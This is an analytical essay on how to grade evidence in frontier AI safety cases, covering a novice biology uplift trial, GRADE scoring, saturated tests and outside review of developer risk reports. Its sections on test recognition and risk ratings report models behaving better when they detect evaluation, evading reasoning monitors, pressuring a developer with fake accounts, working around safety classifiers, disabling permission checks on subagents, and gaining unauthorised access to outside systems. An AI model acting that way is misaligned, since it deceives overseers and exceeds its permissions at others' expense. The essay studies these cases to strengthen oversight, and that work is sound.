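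Whether a safety case or a risk report works better depends on who can stop a release. If a regulator can refuse permission, a safety case forces the developer to meet a stated standard, and failure has consequences. If only the developer decides, outsiders will probably learn more from a risk report. One commenter on Greenblatt's post raised the practical advantage that companies needn't tie risk reports to new models. Anthropic already publishes its Risk Reports on their own schedule.

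### Updating a case for a new version

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies and argue that static evidence no longer supports a safety case once developers retrain a model, give it new tools or combine it with other models. They want people to update the safety case whenever something important changes, and to record which evidence supports which claim in each version.

Suppose the developer in the small case releases a new version that solves 30% of the test tasks. That score is below the danger level of 40%, so the first supporting claim still holds. But 15 points of improvement over six months would raise the score to 45%, so the evidence no longer supports the second claim. The developer would need better safeguards, a shorter approval period or a different argument. An automated system could detect this within minutes of receiving the score.

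Lee and colleagues propose software that builds and updates safety cases, a second tool that checks them, and a registry that keeps approved versions. They also describe earlier work that connects claims to live measurements. Such systems can detect only changes that someone has arranged to measure. No score tracks the assumption that the tasks cover every realistic kind of attack, so a person has to reconsider it.

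*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) offers a standard form for recording such doubts, because people currently describe them inconsistently. A reviewer of a new version could check whether each answer on the old cards still holds.

Lee and colleagues warn that a supplier may change its model without notice. A hospital that built a product on that model may then be relying on a safety case for a system it no longer uses.

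### Testing whether the decision-maker understands

AI can now write a polished safety case that nobody in the company fully understands. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, August 2026) proposes checking directly whether anyone does.

The company would first document why its understanding is good enough, showing that its argument is consistent, rests on facts, and uses simplifications accurate enough for the decision. It would also show that the argument agrees with outside knowledge, or explain why it doesn't. The person responsible would then make a personal statement about the safety argument, the system in its setting, the decision, and how the company has framed that decision. For each, they would have to show that they can explain, reason, predict, challenge and revise. They would also list what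 they don't understand and say whether it matters.

The researchers applied this method to an imaginary robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products, and to the argument of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They found that the method could be used in both cases and led to changes in the analysis. They also designed tests of understanding but didn't try them on anyone, so it is unknown whether the tests can distinguish executives who are well informed from those who have only been briefed well.

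Frequent releases would be a good test of how well the executive can predict results. Before the results for a new version arrive, they could write down which claims are most likely to fail and what finding would stop the release. Someone who had only memorised the previous safety case would probably struggle to do this.

### The Validity Case for decisions about people

*Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes a similar document, called a "Validity Case", for AI that influences who gets a job, medical care or other important services. The document must justify what an institution concludes about a person from the system's output.

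Suppose a hiring system accurately predicts how long employees stay. An employer sees a low prediction, decides that the applicant isn't diligent and rejects the application. The employer would have to answer three questions:

- Does the score measure diligence? People also leave because of bad working conditions or better offers.
- Does the evidence support the supposed relationship, or does something else explain it?
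- Does the evidence apply to this applicant? The employer has records only for people it hired.

Better predictions don't settle the second question. Suppose each extra point on an admissions test adds 0.3 marks at university, each step up in school quality adds 4 marks, and school quality rises by 0.05 steps per test point. A model that uses only test scores will estimate that each test point adds 0.3 + 4 × 0.05 = 0.5 marks. Its predictions may be good, but a university that treats the test as a measure of ability to learn will penalise applicants for having gone to worse schools. More test scores won't correct this without information about the schools.

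If the justification fails, the institution may have to limit how it uses the system, collect more evidence, withdraw its claim or reconsider past decisions. This last step could be especially important when models change often, because an employer may have replaced its hiring system long before a rejected applicant learns that the old one never measured diligence.

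## Grading a biology uplift trial as evidence about later models

Developers who argue that a model gives novices little help in making a biological weapon need evidence about novices as well as about the model. Benchmark results are no longer enough to settle the question. According to METR, by early 2025 OpenAI's o3 model outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew how much this would help someone who had never worked in a laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest public trial to test this.

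### The trial and its result

From June to August 2025, 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, worked alone in a laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. The tasks were harmless stand-ins for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks.

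Four people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%). The risk ratio (the success rate with AI divided by the rate without it) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62.

Less demanding measures favoured AI. The AI group did better at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. On one core task, 69% of the AI group succeeded against 55% of the others, a difference that just missed statistical significance. Hong and colleagues also pooled all five tasks in an analysis they had not planned in advance, and estimated that AI multiplies success at a typical task by 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62 (the upper limit matches the main result's by coincidence). For the three core tasks together, the estimate was 1.32 (0.69 to 2.35).

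Participants with AI found it less helpful as the weeks passed, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them. Both groups rated YouTube above any single AI model.

### Why a non-significant result is not evidence of safety

Only nine people completed the core tasks, so one or two lucky participants could have changed the result. Active Site, the nonprofit that ran the trial, acknowledges this in *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, the risk ratio would have been 1.18 instead of 0.79, and its upper limit would have been about 3.5 instead of 2.62.

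The researchers had expected far more novices to succeed. They planned for success rates of 19% without AI and 40% with it, and about 75 people per group would have been enough to detect that difference. But only 6.6% of the group without AI succeeded. At that rate, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, which would mean a rise to about 12%. The trial would therefore probably have found no significant difference whether AI had no effect or nearly doubled the number of novices who succeeded.

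Forecasts made before the trial's results came out show how easily people can read too much into those results. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 people, including virologists, biosecurity experts and forecasters with good track records. The median forecast was that 12% of novices would succeed without AI and 27% with it. The trial clearly contradicts the second figure. But the two figures imply a risk ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's confidence interval. The forecasters may therefore have been right about how much AI multiplies the success rate, even though they were wrong about how many novices would succeed with it.

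The upper limit is more informative than the lack of significance. A risk ratio of 2.62 means that if 1,000 similar novices tried the tasks, about 66 would succeed without AI and up to 172 with it. By the usual 95% standard, the trial rules out a larger multiple, such as the fivefold increase in a scenario that Parry and colleagues gave their forecasters. Told to assume that a repeat of the trial had found 25% success with AI and 5% without, the forecasters raised their median estimate of the risk of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3% to 0.7%.

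An upper limit on an effect is evidence of safety only if someone has said how large an effect would be acceptable. The trial is reassuring if anything up to a fivefold increase is acceptable, but it leaves the question open if the most we can accept is a doubling. The pooled analysis helps a little, because a log-normal curve that fits its published figures well implies about a 7% chance that AI more than doubled completion of the core tasks. Whether 7% is acceptable depends on what a doubling would lead to.

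### Grading the two claims

The trial could be cited as evidence for two claims, in which "little help" means that AI less than doubles the share of novices who succeed. The first is that mid-2025 models gave novices little help with the trial's core tasks. The second is that a model released in late 2026 gives little help to people trying to build a dangerous virus. Under GRADE, randomized evidence for either claim starts at high certainty.

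**Risk of bias** does not lower the grade for either claim. An independent statistician assigned the groups, and the people who judged the results did not know who had used AI. Thirteen people in the AI group and 12 in the internet group dropped out or missed too many sessions, and the main analysis counted them as failures. Four people in the internet group admitted using AI occasionally, but leaving them out did not change the results. The researchers relaxed some pass marks after the trial had started, including one after it ended, but before they knew who was in which group.

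**Inconsistency** does not lower the grade, because the few other public studies of practical laboratory work were so small or short that they can hardly confirm or contradict this trial.

**Publication bias.** The researchers registered the trial in advance and published a result that surprised many experts. No reduction.

**Imprecision.** The interval runs from AI cutting success by three quarters to AI multiplying it by 2.6, and it is based on nine completions. The lower end hardly matters for a safety claim, but the upper end is well above the limit of two. The evidence therefore loses two levels for both claims. A reviewer who trusted the pooled estimate could defend subtracting only one, since its upper bound for the core tasks is 2.35. But the researchers chose that analysis after seeing the data, and it gains precision by using information from tasks easier than the full sequence.

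**Indirectness.** The first claim concerns the same models, tasks and kind of people as the trial, so indirectness does not lower its grade. The second claim differs from the trial in all three.

The models are the biggest difference. Participants mainly used models available in June 2025, but they also got GPT-5 for about the last two weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 for the last five sessions. The evaluation lag was about six months, which is short for a randomized trial, but Opus 4.6 was already on sale when the results came out in February 2026.

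There is also direct evidence that the change of model matters. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) used the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI to re-examine a planning decision in one core task, which people could make entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as choosing correctly. Only 12 of them completed the task, which made practical skill look like the main obstacle. But the notebooks showed that only 29 had used a workable plan in their last attempt. Twelve successes out of 29 is 41%, about twice the rate from the original count, so bad advice from the models may have caused many of the failures.

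Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. Better advice doesn't guarantee that novices would succeed, and the 29 people with workable plans may already have been more able than the rest. Still, reviewers have a specific reason to expect a larger effect from newer models. The panel on avian influenza downgraded the evidence by two levels for a similar reason.

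People in late 2026 have also had more practice with AI than the trial's participants, who had four hours of training in how to use it. In the AI group, 40% never showed a model a picture of their work. An attacker might have more than eight weeks, work in a team or be more determined than a paid volunteer.

The stand-in tasks could make the trial overstate or understate how much AI would help an attacker. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the materials, which an attacker would need to find. They also did the tasks separately instead of combining them into one project. AI might or might not help an attacker find the resources and combine the tasks. Most of Parry and colleagues' forecasters thought that success at the trial's tasks would correlate closely with success at building a real virus, but this is their opinion rather than a test result.

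Any of these differences might justify taking off one level, and the change of models probably justifies two by itself.

| | Mid-2025 models, trial's tasks | Late-2026 model, dangerous virus |
|---|---|---|
| Starting grade | High | High |
| Risk of bias | 0 | 0 |
| Inconsistency | 0 | 0 |
| Publication bias | 0 | 0 |
| Imprecision | −2 | −2 |
| Indirectness | 0 | −2 |
| Final grade | Low | Very low |

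The second claim would still fall to the bottom of the scale even if we subtracted one level fewer for indirectness. A much larger trial of the same mid-2025 models could raise the first claim to high, but the second would stay at low or below because adding participants doesn't address the change of model.

The obvious way to improve the second grade is to repeat the trial with newer models. METR suggests running such trials about twice a year to check whether the benchmarks that developers run on every model are still a good guide. The first trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, but most of the cost was fixed, and adding another model is cheap once the participants are in place. METR limits the proposal to releases that a developer can reverse.

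A repeat of the same size would easily detect a rise in the success rate from 5% to 25%, but might well be inconclusive if the effect were smaller. After learning the 2025 results, the median forecaster expected only 7% of the AI group to succeed in a 2026 repeat. Researchers would need about 305 people per group to rule out an increase of 5 percentage points with 80% power at a one-sided 5% level, assuming AI makes no difference and 6.6% succeed with or without it.

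### How strict should the test be?

Researchers disagree about whether trials like this should use significance tests at all. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) offers 33 guidelines for studies of how AI affects people's performance. For new claims that AI causes an effect, it recommends a p-value below 0.005 instead of the usual 0.05. A p-value is the probability, if AI had no effect, of finding a difference at least as large as the one observed. The paper's reasoning is that early studies set precedents and researchers in a young field make many choices that can produce a positive result by accident. A looser threshold may be enough for a direct replication or a registered trial with more than 1,000 people per group.

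Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) take nearly the opposite view in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*. At Los Alamos National Laboratory, they randomly assigned 10 employees without laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished a harmless three-day task, compared with one of the five without. After those who had failed tried again, the totals rose to four with AI and three without. Tests confirmed the right product for three people with AI and two without. The researchers helped people who got stuck.

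With groups this small, chance alone would produce a first-attempt result at least this favourable to AI about 26% of the time. No result could have met the stricter standard on an ordinary two-sided test. Even if all five people with AI had succeeded and all five without it had failed, the p-value would have been 0.008.

Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude that formal hypothesis testing doesn't make sense for such studies, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation and the outcomes are too hard to measure. They prefer to record in detail how people use AI and where they go wrong. In early sessions, for example, they noticed that a version of ChatGPT with video and voice kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The problem seemed to disappear when they switched to o1. A test of completion rates would not have found this error, but the change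 after the switch shows how quickly such observations can become outdated.

The two approaches risk different mistakes. A strict threshold makes false alarms less likely, but it makes a real danger easier to miss. The table shows roughly what would happen with one-sided tests in a trial the size of Hong and colleagues'. The last column assumes that there is a 10% chance AI doubles the odds of success, and that missing this effect would be 50 times as bad as a false alarm.

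| Threshold for declaring a danger | False alarms if AI has no effect | Chance of missing a doubling of the odds | Expected cost, in false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 0.5% | 90% | 4.5 |
| 0.05 | 5% | 64% | 3.2 |
| 0.20 | 20% | 33% | 1.8 |

The strictest rule has the highest expected loss because it misses nine out of ten real dangers. But with these figures, a developer would do better still by skipping the trial and treating the model as dangerous, which has an expected loss of 0.9. Anthropic took much the same approach to known weapons (CB-1) with Opus 5.

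Giving up tests altogether has a different weakness. Careful observation can reveal a danger before there is enough data for a significant result, but without a rule set in advance, a developer who wants to release the model can call the observations inconclusive. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies, but a company deciding whether to release a model does.

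A regulator would do better to ask whether the trial shows that any help AI gives novices is below a stated limit, rather than whether it shows that AI helps them. An inconclusive trial then counts as a failure to show safety, and a strict significance threshold makes it harder to approve a dangerous model by mistake. The guidelines already suggest equivalence tests, which check whether an effect is smaller than a limit chosen in advance, and warn that a large p-value doesn't show that there is no effect. At the 0.005 level, ruling out a 5-point increase would take about 575 people per group instead of 305. That is expensive, but the party that wants to show its product is safe would pay for it.

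### Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.1 with people

Developers seldom have eight weeks for a trial before a release. In September 2026, Anthropic relied on shorter exercises with people to judge whether the model shared by Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 could replace the scarce experts needed to develop a novel weapon (CB-2).

In the first exercise, specialists in biological and chemical defence developed attack scenarios with the model and rated its help from 0 to 4. A score of 3 meant as useful as consulting a knowledgeable specialist, and 4 meant comparable to a world-leading expert. The biologists' median score was 2. Two chemists thought the model was about as good as a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4. The biologists who had also tested Mythos 5 rated the new model the same or lower. The experts judged the resulting scenarios largely feasible, but there were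 no scenarios that the same experts had written alone for comparison, so it is hard to say how much of that was due to the model.

In the second exercise, five biologists with PhDs, each paired with someone skilled at using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from an engineered disease. Two teams had specialists in plant disease and three had general microbiologists. The specialist teams scored slightly higher on average, but the graders couldn't reliably tell the two kinds of team apart, and the best general team beat one of the specialist teams on every measure. Seven of nine participants said they could not have done the task without the model.

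This second result is more worrying than the first, because CB-2 is about whether AI can make up for missing expertise. Anthropic agrees that the generalists largely overcame the gap in this scenario. But every team had the model, so the exercise can't show how much of the gap the model closed. Five teams are also too few for a reliable comparison. Even if both specialist teams had beaten all three general teams, that result would occur by luck one time in ten.

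In the third exercise, scientifically trained fellows at Anthropic tried to design a harmful agent. The model contributed a lot to the design, but reviewers rated the plans only marginally feasible because of large gaps in the practical details.

| | Hong and colleagues' trial | Anthropic's exercises |
|---|---|---|
| People | 153 novices | Experts, five biologists with AI specialists, and Anthropic fellows |
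| Comparison without AI | Yes, randomized | None |
| Model | Mid-2025 models | Mostly an early snapshot of the new model |
| Outcome | Completed practical work | Ratings of plans and of the model's help |

These exercises strongly influenced the decision. The automated tests were inconclusive because Mythos 5.1 matched the best human performers on one biological design task. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of CB-2 because of weaknesses people noticed when working with it. The model rarely had original ideas, went along with poor plans, sometimes misreported the findings of published studies, and gave confident estimates that turned out to be guesses.

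Under GRADE, the claim that Mythos 5.1 can't replace scarce experts would get a very low grade. There was no comparison group, few people took part, and most of the outcomes were opinions. Participants generally used an early snapshot without the usual training to refuse harmful requests, and Anthropic suspects the weaknesses were more pronounced in this snapshot than in the released model. That would make the released model look safer than it is. Anthropic says this modestly lowers its confidence.

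The exercises' big advantage over the 2025 trial is that they tested nearly the right model. Anthropic could keep that advantage and add a comparison group. If it gave the crop problem to ten similar teams and randomly chose five to work without the model, the chance of all five AI teams outscoring the other five by luck would be 1 in 252. METR warns that expert trials are harder to run than novice trials, because experts are harder to recruit and success at new research is harder to define. But Anthropic already had the task, the graders and a 16-hour format.

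Anthropic may have done some controlled work already. Its April system card for Mythos Preview had separate sections on two biology uplift trials. The September card mentions uplift trials among its methods and cites them in its conclusions, but gives no results from them. If Anthropic published the number of participants, the success rates and the upper limits, outsiders could judge how much those trials add.

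Anthropic treated its conclusion that Fable 5.1 was below the CB-2 threshold as provisional. It still gave the model the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, which are stricter than those for weaker models such as Opus 5.

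## Where medical and educational grading fails for frontier models

Researchers in medicine and education developed their evidence scales for things like drugs, screening programmes and reading courses. Reviewers in those fields can usually make four assumptions that are doubtful for frontier models: that a product behaves the same way outside a study as in it, that its harms are common enough to be counted, that the test still separates better products from worse ones, and that whoever grades the evidence has no stake in the result.

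### Models that recognise tests

A statin lowers cholesterol whether or not researchers are watching, but a language model may act differently if it notices clues that it is in a test, such as an invented company or a suspiciously easy chance to cheat. The ability to tell that it is in a test is called evaluation awareness. If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, good results are weak evidence of how it will behave with users.

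OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, reports more signs that the model knew it was being evaluated. In some tests, the model was also better at evading monitors that read its reasoning. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 is among the most capable models it has tested at controlling what appears in its extended thinking (the reasoning a model writes before it answers), and calls this weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. This control also makes counting how often a model writes "this is a test" a less reliable way to measure awareness.

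Evaluators who agree on test results can still disagree about how a model's awareness of being tested affected them. During tests by Britain's AISI, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real software developer to approve malicious code, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). No other model in the tests was as aggressive, according to both AISI and Anthropic. The two organisations differ on why newer models did better. Training may have improved them, or they may have noticed the evaluation. If the second explanation is right, the newer models might be no safer.

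One way to separate the explanations is to look inside the model. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* describes how Anthropic searches a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while working) for signs of awareness that doesn't appear in its written output. Researchers then suppress those signals and rerun the test.

Suppose an older model misbehaves in 80 of 1,000 tests and a newer one in 10. If suppressing the newer model's awareness of being tested raises its count to about 80, its good behaviour probably depended on recognising the test. If the count stays near 10, training is the better explanation for the improvement. Any interference might make a model behave worse, so researchers also need to suppress an unrelated signal by the same amount as a control, and they can suppress only the signals of awareness they have found.

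A developer can do an easier check by replaying real tasks, with users' details removed, to see whether the model behaves differently from how it does in artificial ones. This works for common behaviour, such as ignoring an instruction. It is less useful for finding out how a model responds to a chance to do serious damage, because ordinary tasks seldom contain one.

GRADE lets reviewers lower the grade for indirectness, which applies here because behaviour in a test is indirect evidence about behaviour in use. This works well when someone has measured how much awareness of being tested changes the results. Without a measurement, reviewers have no way to know how many levels to lower the grade, if any.

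Evaluation awareness can also weaken several parts of an argument at once. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) argues that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly because of experience with earlier models and partly because of its alignment assessment of the current ones. If the earlier models also recognised their tests, both reasons have the same flaw. Anthropic acknowledges as a limitation that awareness may be more widespread than it believes. Five months earlier, METR (2026) had raised evaluation awareness as its main disagreement with Anthropic's sabotage report on Opus 4.6.

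### Harms too rare to count

If a model passes all of *n* independent tests, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n* at 95% confidence, a shortcut statisticians call the rule of three. A developer therefore needs about 3 million tests without a failure to show that a model fails less than once in a million uses. If the model fails one test, the limit rises to about 4.7/*n*, and the developer needs about 4.7 million tests.

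Running 3 million tests is feasible if the tests are short. If each takes five minutes, a developer running 1,000 copies of the model could finish in about ten days. But if each test is a task that takes an AI agent eight hours, the same 1,000 copies would need nearly three years.

The tests also have to be independent and resemble real use. A developer might reach 3 million tests by running 3,000 scenarios 1,000 times each. If the scenario largely determines what the model does, the developer has in effect tested only 3,000 situations, and the limit is closer to 1 in 1,000 than 1 in a million.

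Evaluation awareness makes this much worse. Suppose the model recognises a fraction *r* of the tests it would otherwise fail and behaves perfectly in those. The tests then reveal only a fraction 1 − *r* of its failures, and the upper limit on its failure rate in real use becomes 3 / (*n*(1 − *r*)). The table shows what 3 million tests with no observed failures would establish.

| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper limit on failures in real use |
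|---|---|
| 0% | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 90% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 99% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 99.9% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 100% | None |

In the last row, 3 billion tests would be no better than three. In the other rows, more tests would help, but a developer can't tell how much without knowing *r*. A developer that has already paid for a million tests should probably put any further money into estimating *r*.

When serious harm is too rare to measure, the best response is to count warning signs that occur often enough to measure. For example, Anthropic's monitoring of internal use found rare cases of Mythos 5.1 working around safety classifiers, and very rare cases of it launching subagents (other AI agents that do part of the work) with permission checks switched off.

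Suppose a model disables a permission check once in 20,000 tasks, and serious harm follows in at most one of every 50 such cases. The rate of serious harm is then at most 1 in a million tasks. By the rule of three, establishing the 1 in 50 limit takes 150 cases without serious harm. If the developer waits for those cases to occur naturally, it will need 150 × 20,000 = 3 million tasks, as many as it would need to establish the 1 in a million rate directly. It can save time only by creating the cases artificially, for example by starting the model in a system where the checks are already off. It then needs only 150 tests, but they must be realistic enough that the model doesn't recognise them as tests.

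Warning signs also can't reveal harms that occur without them. They are useful for learning about known kinds of failure, but they are poor evidence that no other kinds exist.

### Tests that no longer separate models

A test is saturated when the models taking it score so close to the maximum that it can't show which is better. Suppose one model fails 1% of tasks of a certain kind and another fails 0.1%. On a test with 40 such tasks, there is a 64% chance that both get full marks, although the first fails ten times as often. Saturation is a bigger problem for a safety claim based on inability, because the developer needs to show that a model is below a danger level, and a full score sets no upper limit on what the model can do.

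Anthropic had already stopped relying on a saturated set of AI research tasks. It then found that a test of political manipulation, described in the online summary *Agentic Influence Campaigns*, was also saturated.

The test runs on a simulated social media platform with moderation and opposition. In one scenario, the model has to run a campaign of fake grassroots accounts to discourage people from voting. Anthropic uses a "helpful-only" version of each model, without the usual training to refuse.

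In July, Anthropic reported in its Opus 5 system card that the helpful-only model was well below the capability needed to run such a campaign on its own. In its Mythos 5.1 system card, published less than six weeks later in September, the company reported that the helpful-only model scored within the range it associates with its Tier 2 threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test seemed saturated and its targets were simulated people.

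The July test, which gave a reassuring result, also used simulated targets. Anthropic can defend treating the two results differently if simulated people are easier to manipulate than real ones. A model that fails to manipulate easy targets will probably fail with hard ones too, but success with easy targets is much weaker evidence that it would succeed with hard ones. If simulated people are harder to manipulate, the July result is less reassuring and the September result is alarming. A trial with consenting volunteers and harmless messages could help settle which is true. Until then, the September result should count as a failure to show safety, like an inconclusive uplift trial.

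Outside evaluators also run out of hard tests. METR (2026) tested Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to find a quick upper limit on the model's abilities. Mythos 5 solved some tasks that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR could not set a limit. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, but it based that judgment partly on past trends and a little information from Anthropic.

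Harder tests are the obvious remedy, but they take time to write and may soon become too easy. Measuring speed or cost is often better than counting passes. METR's comparison of Opus 4.6 and Fable 5 could separate the two models because it measured how long people took to reach the same result, and there is usually room to be faster. But faster times don't show how much capability is dangerous, so someone still has to set that level before seeing the results.

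### From "very low" to "low"

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for February rated the risk of sabotage by its models "very low but not negligible". The Opus 5 system card of 24 July still rated alignment risk as very low. Three weeks later, the company raised its rating to low and cited recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026).

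Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. All four happened during cybersecurity evaluations built by the same partner, not in customer use. Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet.

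In these incidents, a model had been told that a real system was part of a test, and real organisations bore the consequences. This differs from developers' usual worry, which is that a model will recognise a test and behave better than it would in real use.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote to Congress that the incidents were best understood as a result of the misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals, and later retreated from that letter. The misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but it leaves open whether they should have noticed and stopped.

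Anthropic found the first three incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts. It found the fourth, from January, only in August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR. It then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. A first scan checked these for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The wider search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

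That is reassuring, but less so than the size of the search suggests. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is about 1 in 120 million, while three in 141,000 is 1 in 47,000. Neither is the failure rate a decision-maker needs, because in many of the transcripts the model had no chance to break into anything. The search also found all four known cases, but a method that misses about half of all incidents could still do that 5% of the time, by the same reasoning as the rule of three.

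Anthropic was right not to wait for a new trial or a new model before changing its rating. But it attributes the change to increased uncertainty, and a single scale from "very low" upwards can't show whether the estimated risk has grown or the evidence for the estimate has weakened. GRADE would report the estimated risk and the strength of the evidence separately. Anthropic did something similar in February when it rated the risk from novel biological and chemical weapons as low "but with substantial uncertainty".

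Another rating changed because a safeguard had not worked as intended. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary, notes that the company also raised its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after disclosing an eleven-month gap in its classifiers. A pre-release trial could not have found a gap that opened later, but regular checks that the classifiers were running might have found it within days.

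### Who checks the developer

Anthropic wrote the report, chose the scale and assigned the ratings. In October, METR published *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), an outside assessment of the report's case on misalignment. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk of catastrophe low, but they thought so mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

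When models change every few weeks, a rating based on an inability argument (that a model is safe because it isn't capable of causing the harm) could soon be out of date. Inability arguments are the most likely to fail when a new version arrives.

Jurkovic and colleagues called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". They also weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. A method that would give the same answer whether the risk was low or high provides no evidence about the risk, even if its answer is correct.

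Reviewers who read the internal version of the report saw examples missing from the public version, which led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who graded only the public report would have given the monitoring too much credit. Medicine has the same problem when companies leave disappointing trials unpublished.

The reviewers had limited independence. They worked only from the internal report, and Anthropic could redact their review or veto its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and METR says that none of its conclusions changed. METR's earlier assessment of Mythos 5.1 depended even more on Anthropic. METR (2026) had ten business days of access and ran a few tests of its own, but relied mainly on Anthropic's scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. METR was unpaid, and Anthropic could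 review and edit the text before METR approved it.

Access has since improved. A Japanese news report, *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* (春夏冬, 2026), describes terms announced on 15 October that give six METR staff nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Under those terms, Anthropic cannot veto publication of the staff's risk analysis.

METR had already judged in May, with access to some unpublished material, that the February report didn't adequately support its conclusion about the risk that AI could dangerously speed up research by automating it (METR, 2026). METR had much fuller access for its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), in which it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low but thought they might plausibly have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

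| METR's review, 2026 | Evidence METR saw | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| March: sabotage by Opus 4.6 | Unredacted report and other material | Evaluation awareness may weaken the alignment evidence |
| May: automated research, February report | Some unpublished material | The report doesn't adequately support its conclusion |
| October: misalignment, August report | Internal report only | Risk probably low, but the case for it is inadequate |
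| November: automated research, August report | Internal report and extensive unpublished data | Risk low, but a warning threshold may have been crossed |

METR's greater access to evidence doesn't extend to everyone else. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still publish its overall conclusions and a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. But much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

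Cotra (2026), who worked on one of METR's investigations, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that developers' safety claims are currently too vague to verify, and that outside investigators should concentrate on producing and publishing concrete evidence. Other scientists could then judge the evaluators too, which would make it harder for a company to get away with choosing friendly evaluators.

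Anthropic's worry about helping competitors is reasonable, especially if faster AI research is one of the risks. Giving a second evaluator the same access would be a useful compromise. If the two teams read the confidential evidence separately and disagreed, the public would learn that the conclusion depended heavily on judgement, without learning any secrets.

### Milder forms in medicine and schools

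Drug trials and school studies have versions of all these problems. Patients may take their pills more reliably when researchers are checking, and teachers may prepare unusually good lessons for an observer. Researchers can reduce these effects by using routine records or hiding which treatment a patient receives. Their job is easier than an AI evaluator's because a patient's liver processes a drug the same way whether or not the patient is in a trial.

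Drug trials also miss rare harms, so doctors and regulators keep monitoring drugs after approval, and evidence about the same molecule can build up for decades. AI developers can observe millions of uses in far less time, which helps them find common faults. It helps much less with catastrophes, because even the first may be intolerable.

School tests also reach a ceiling when too many pupils get full marks. But one year's pupils are usually much like the last year's, so a good test can stay useful for a long time. The influence test, by contrast, went from clearly informative to inconclusive between two summer model releases.

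The closest parallel with frontier models is the assessor's lack of independence. Drug companies pay for many of the trials of their own products, and education companies often fund studies of theirs. Medicine's main advantage is that someone outside the company may hold the full record. Researchers could count the antidepressant trials missing from journals because the FDA had records of all 74. A regulator could require frontier model developers to register each major safety test before running it and to state what result would count as a failure. Outsiders would then know which results were missing, even when they couldn't see the confidential details.
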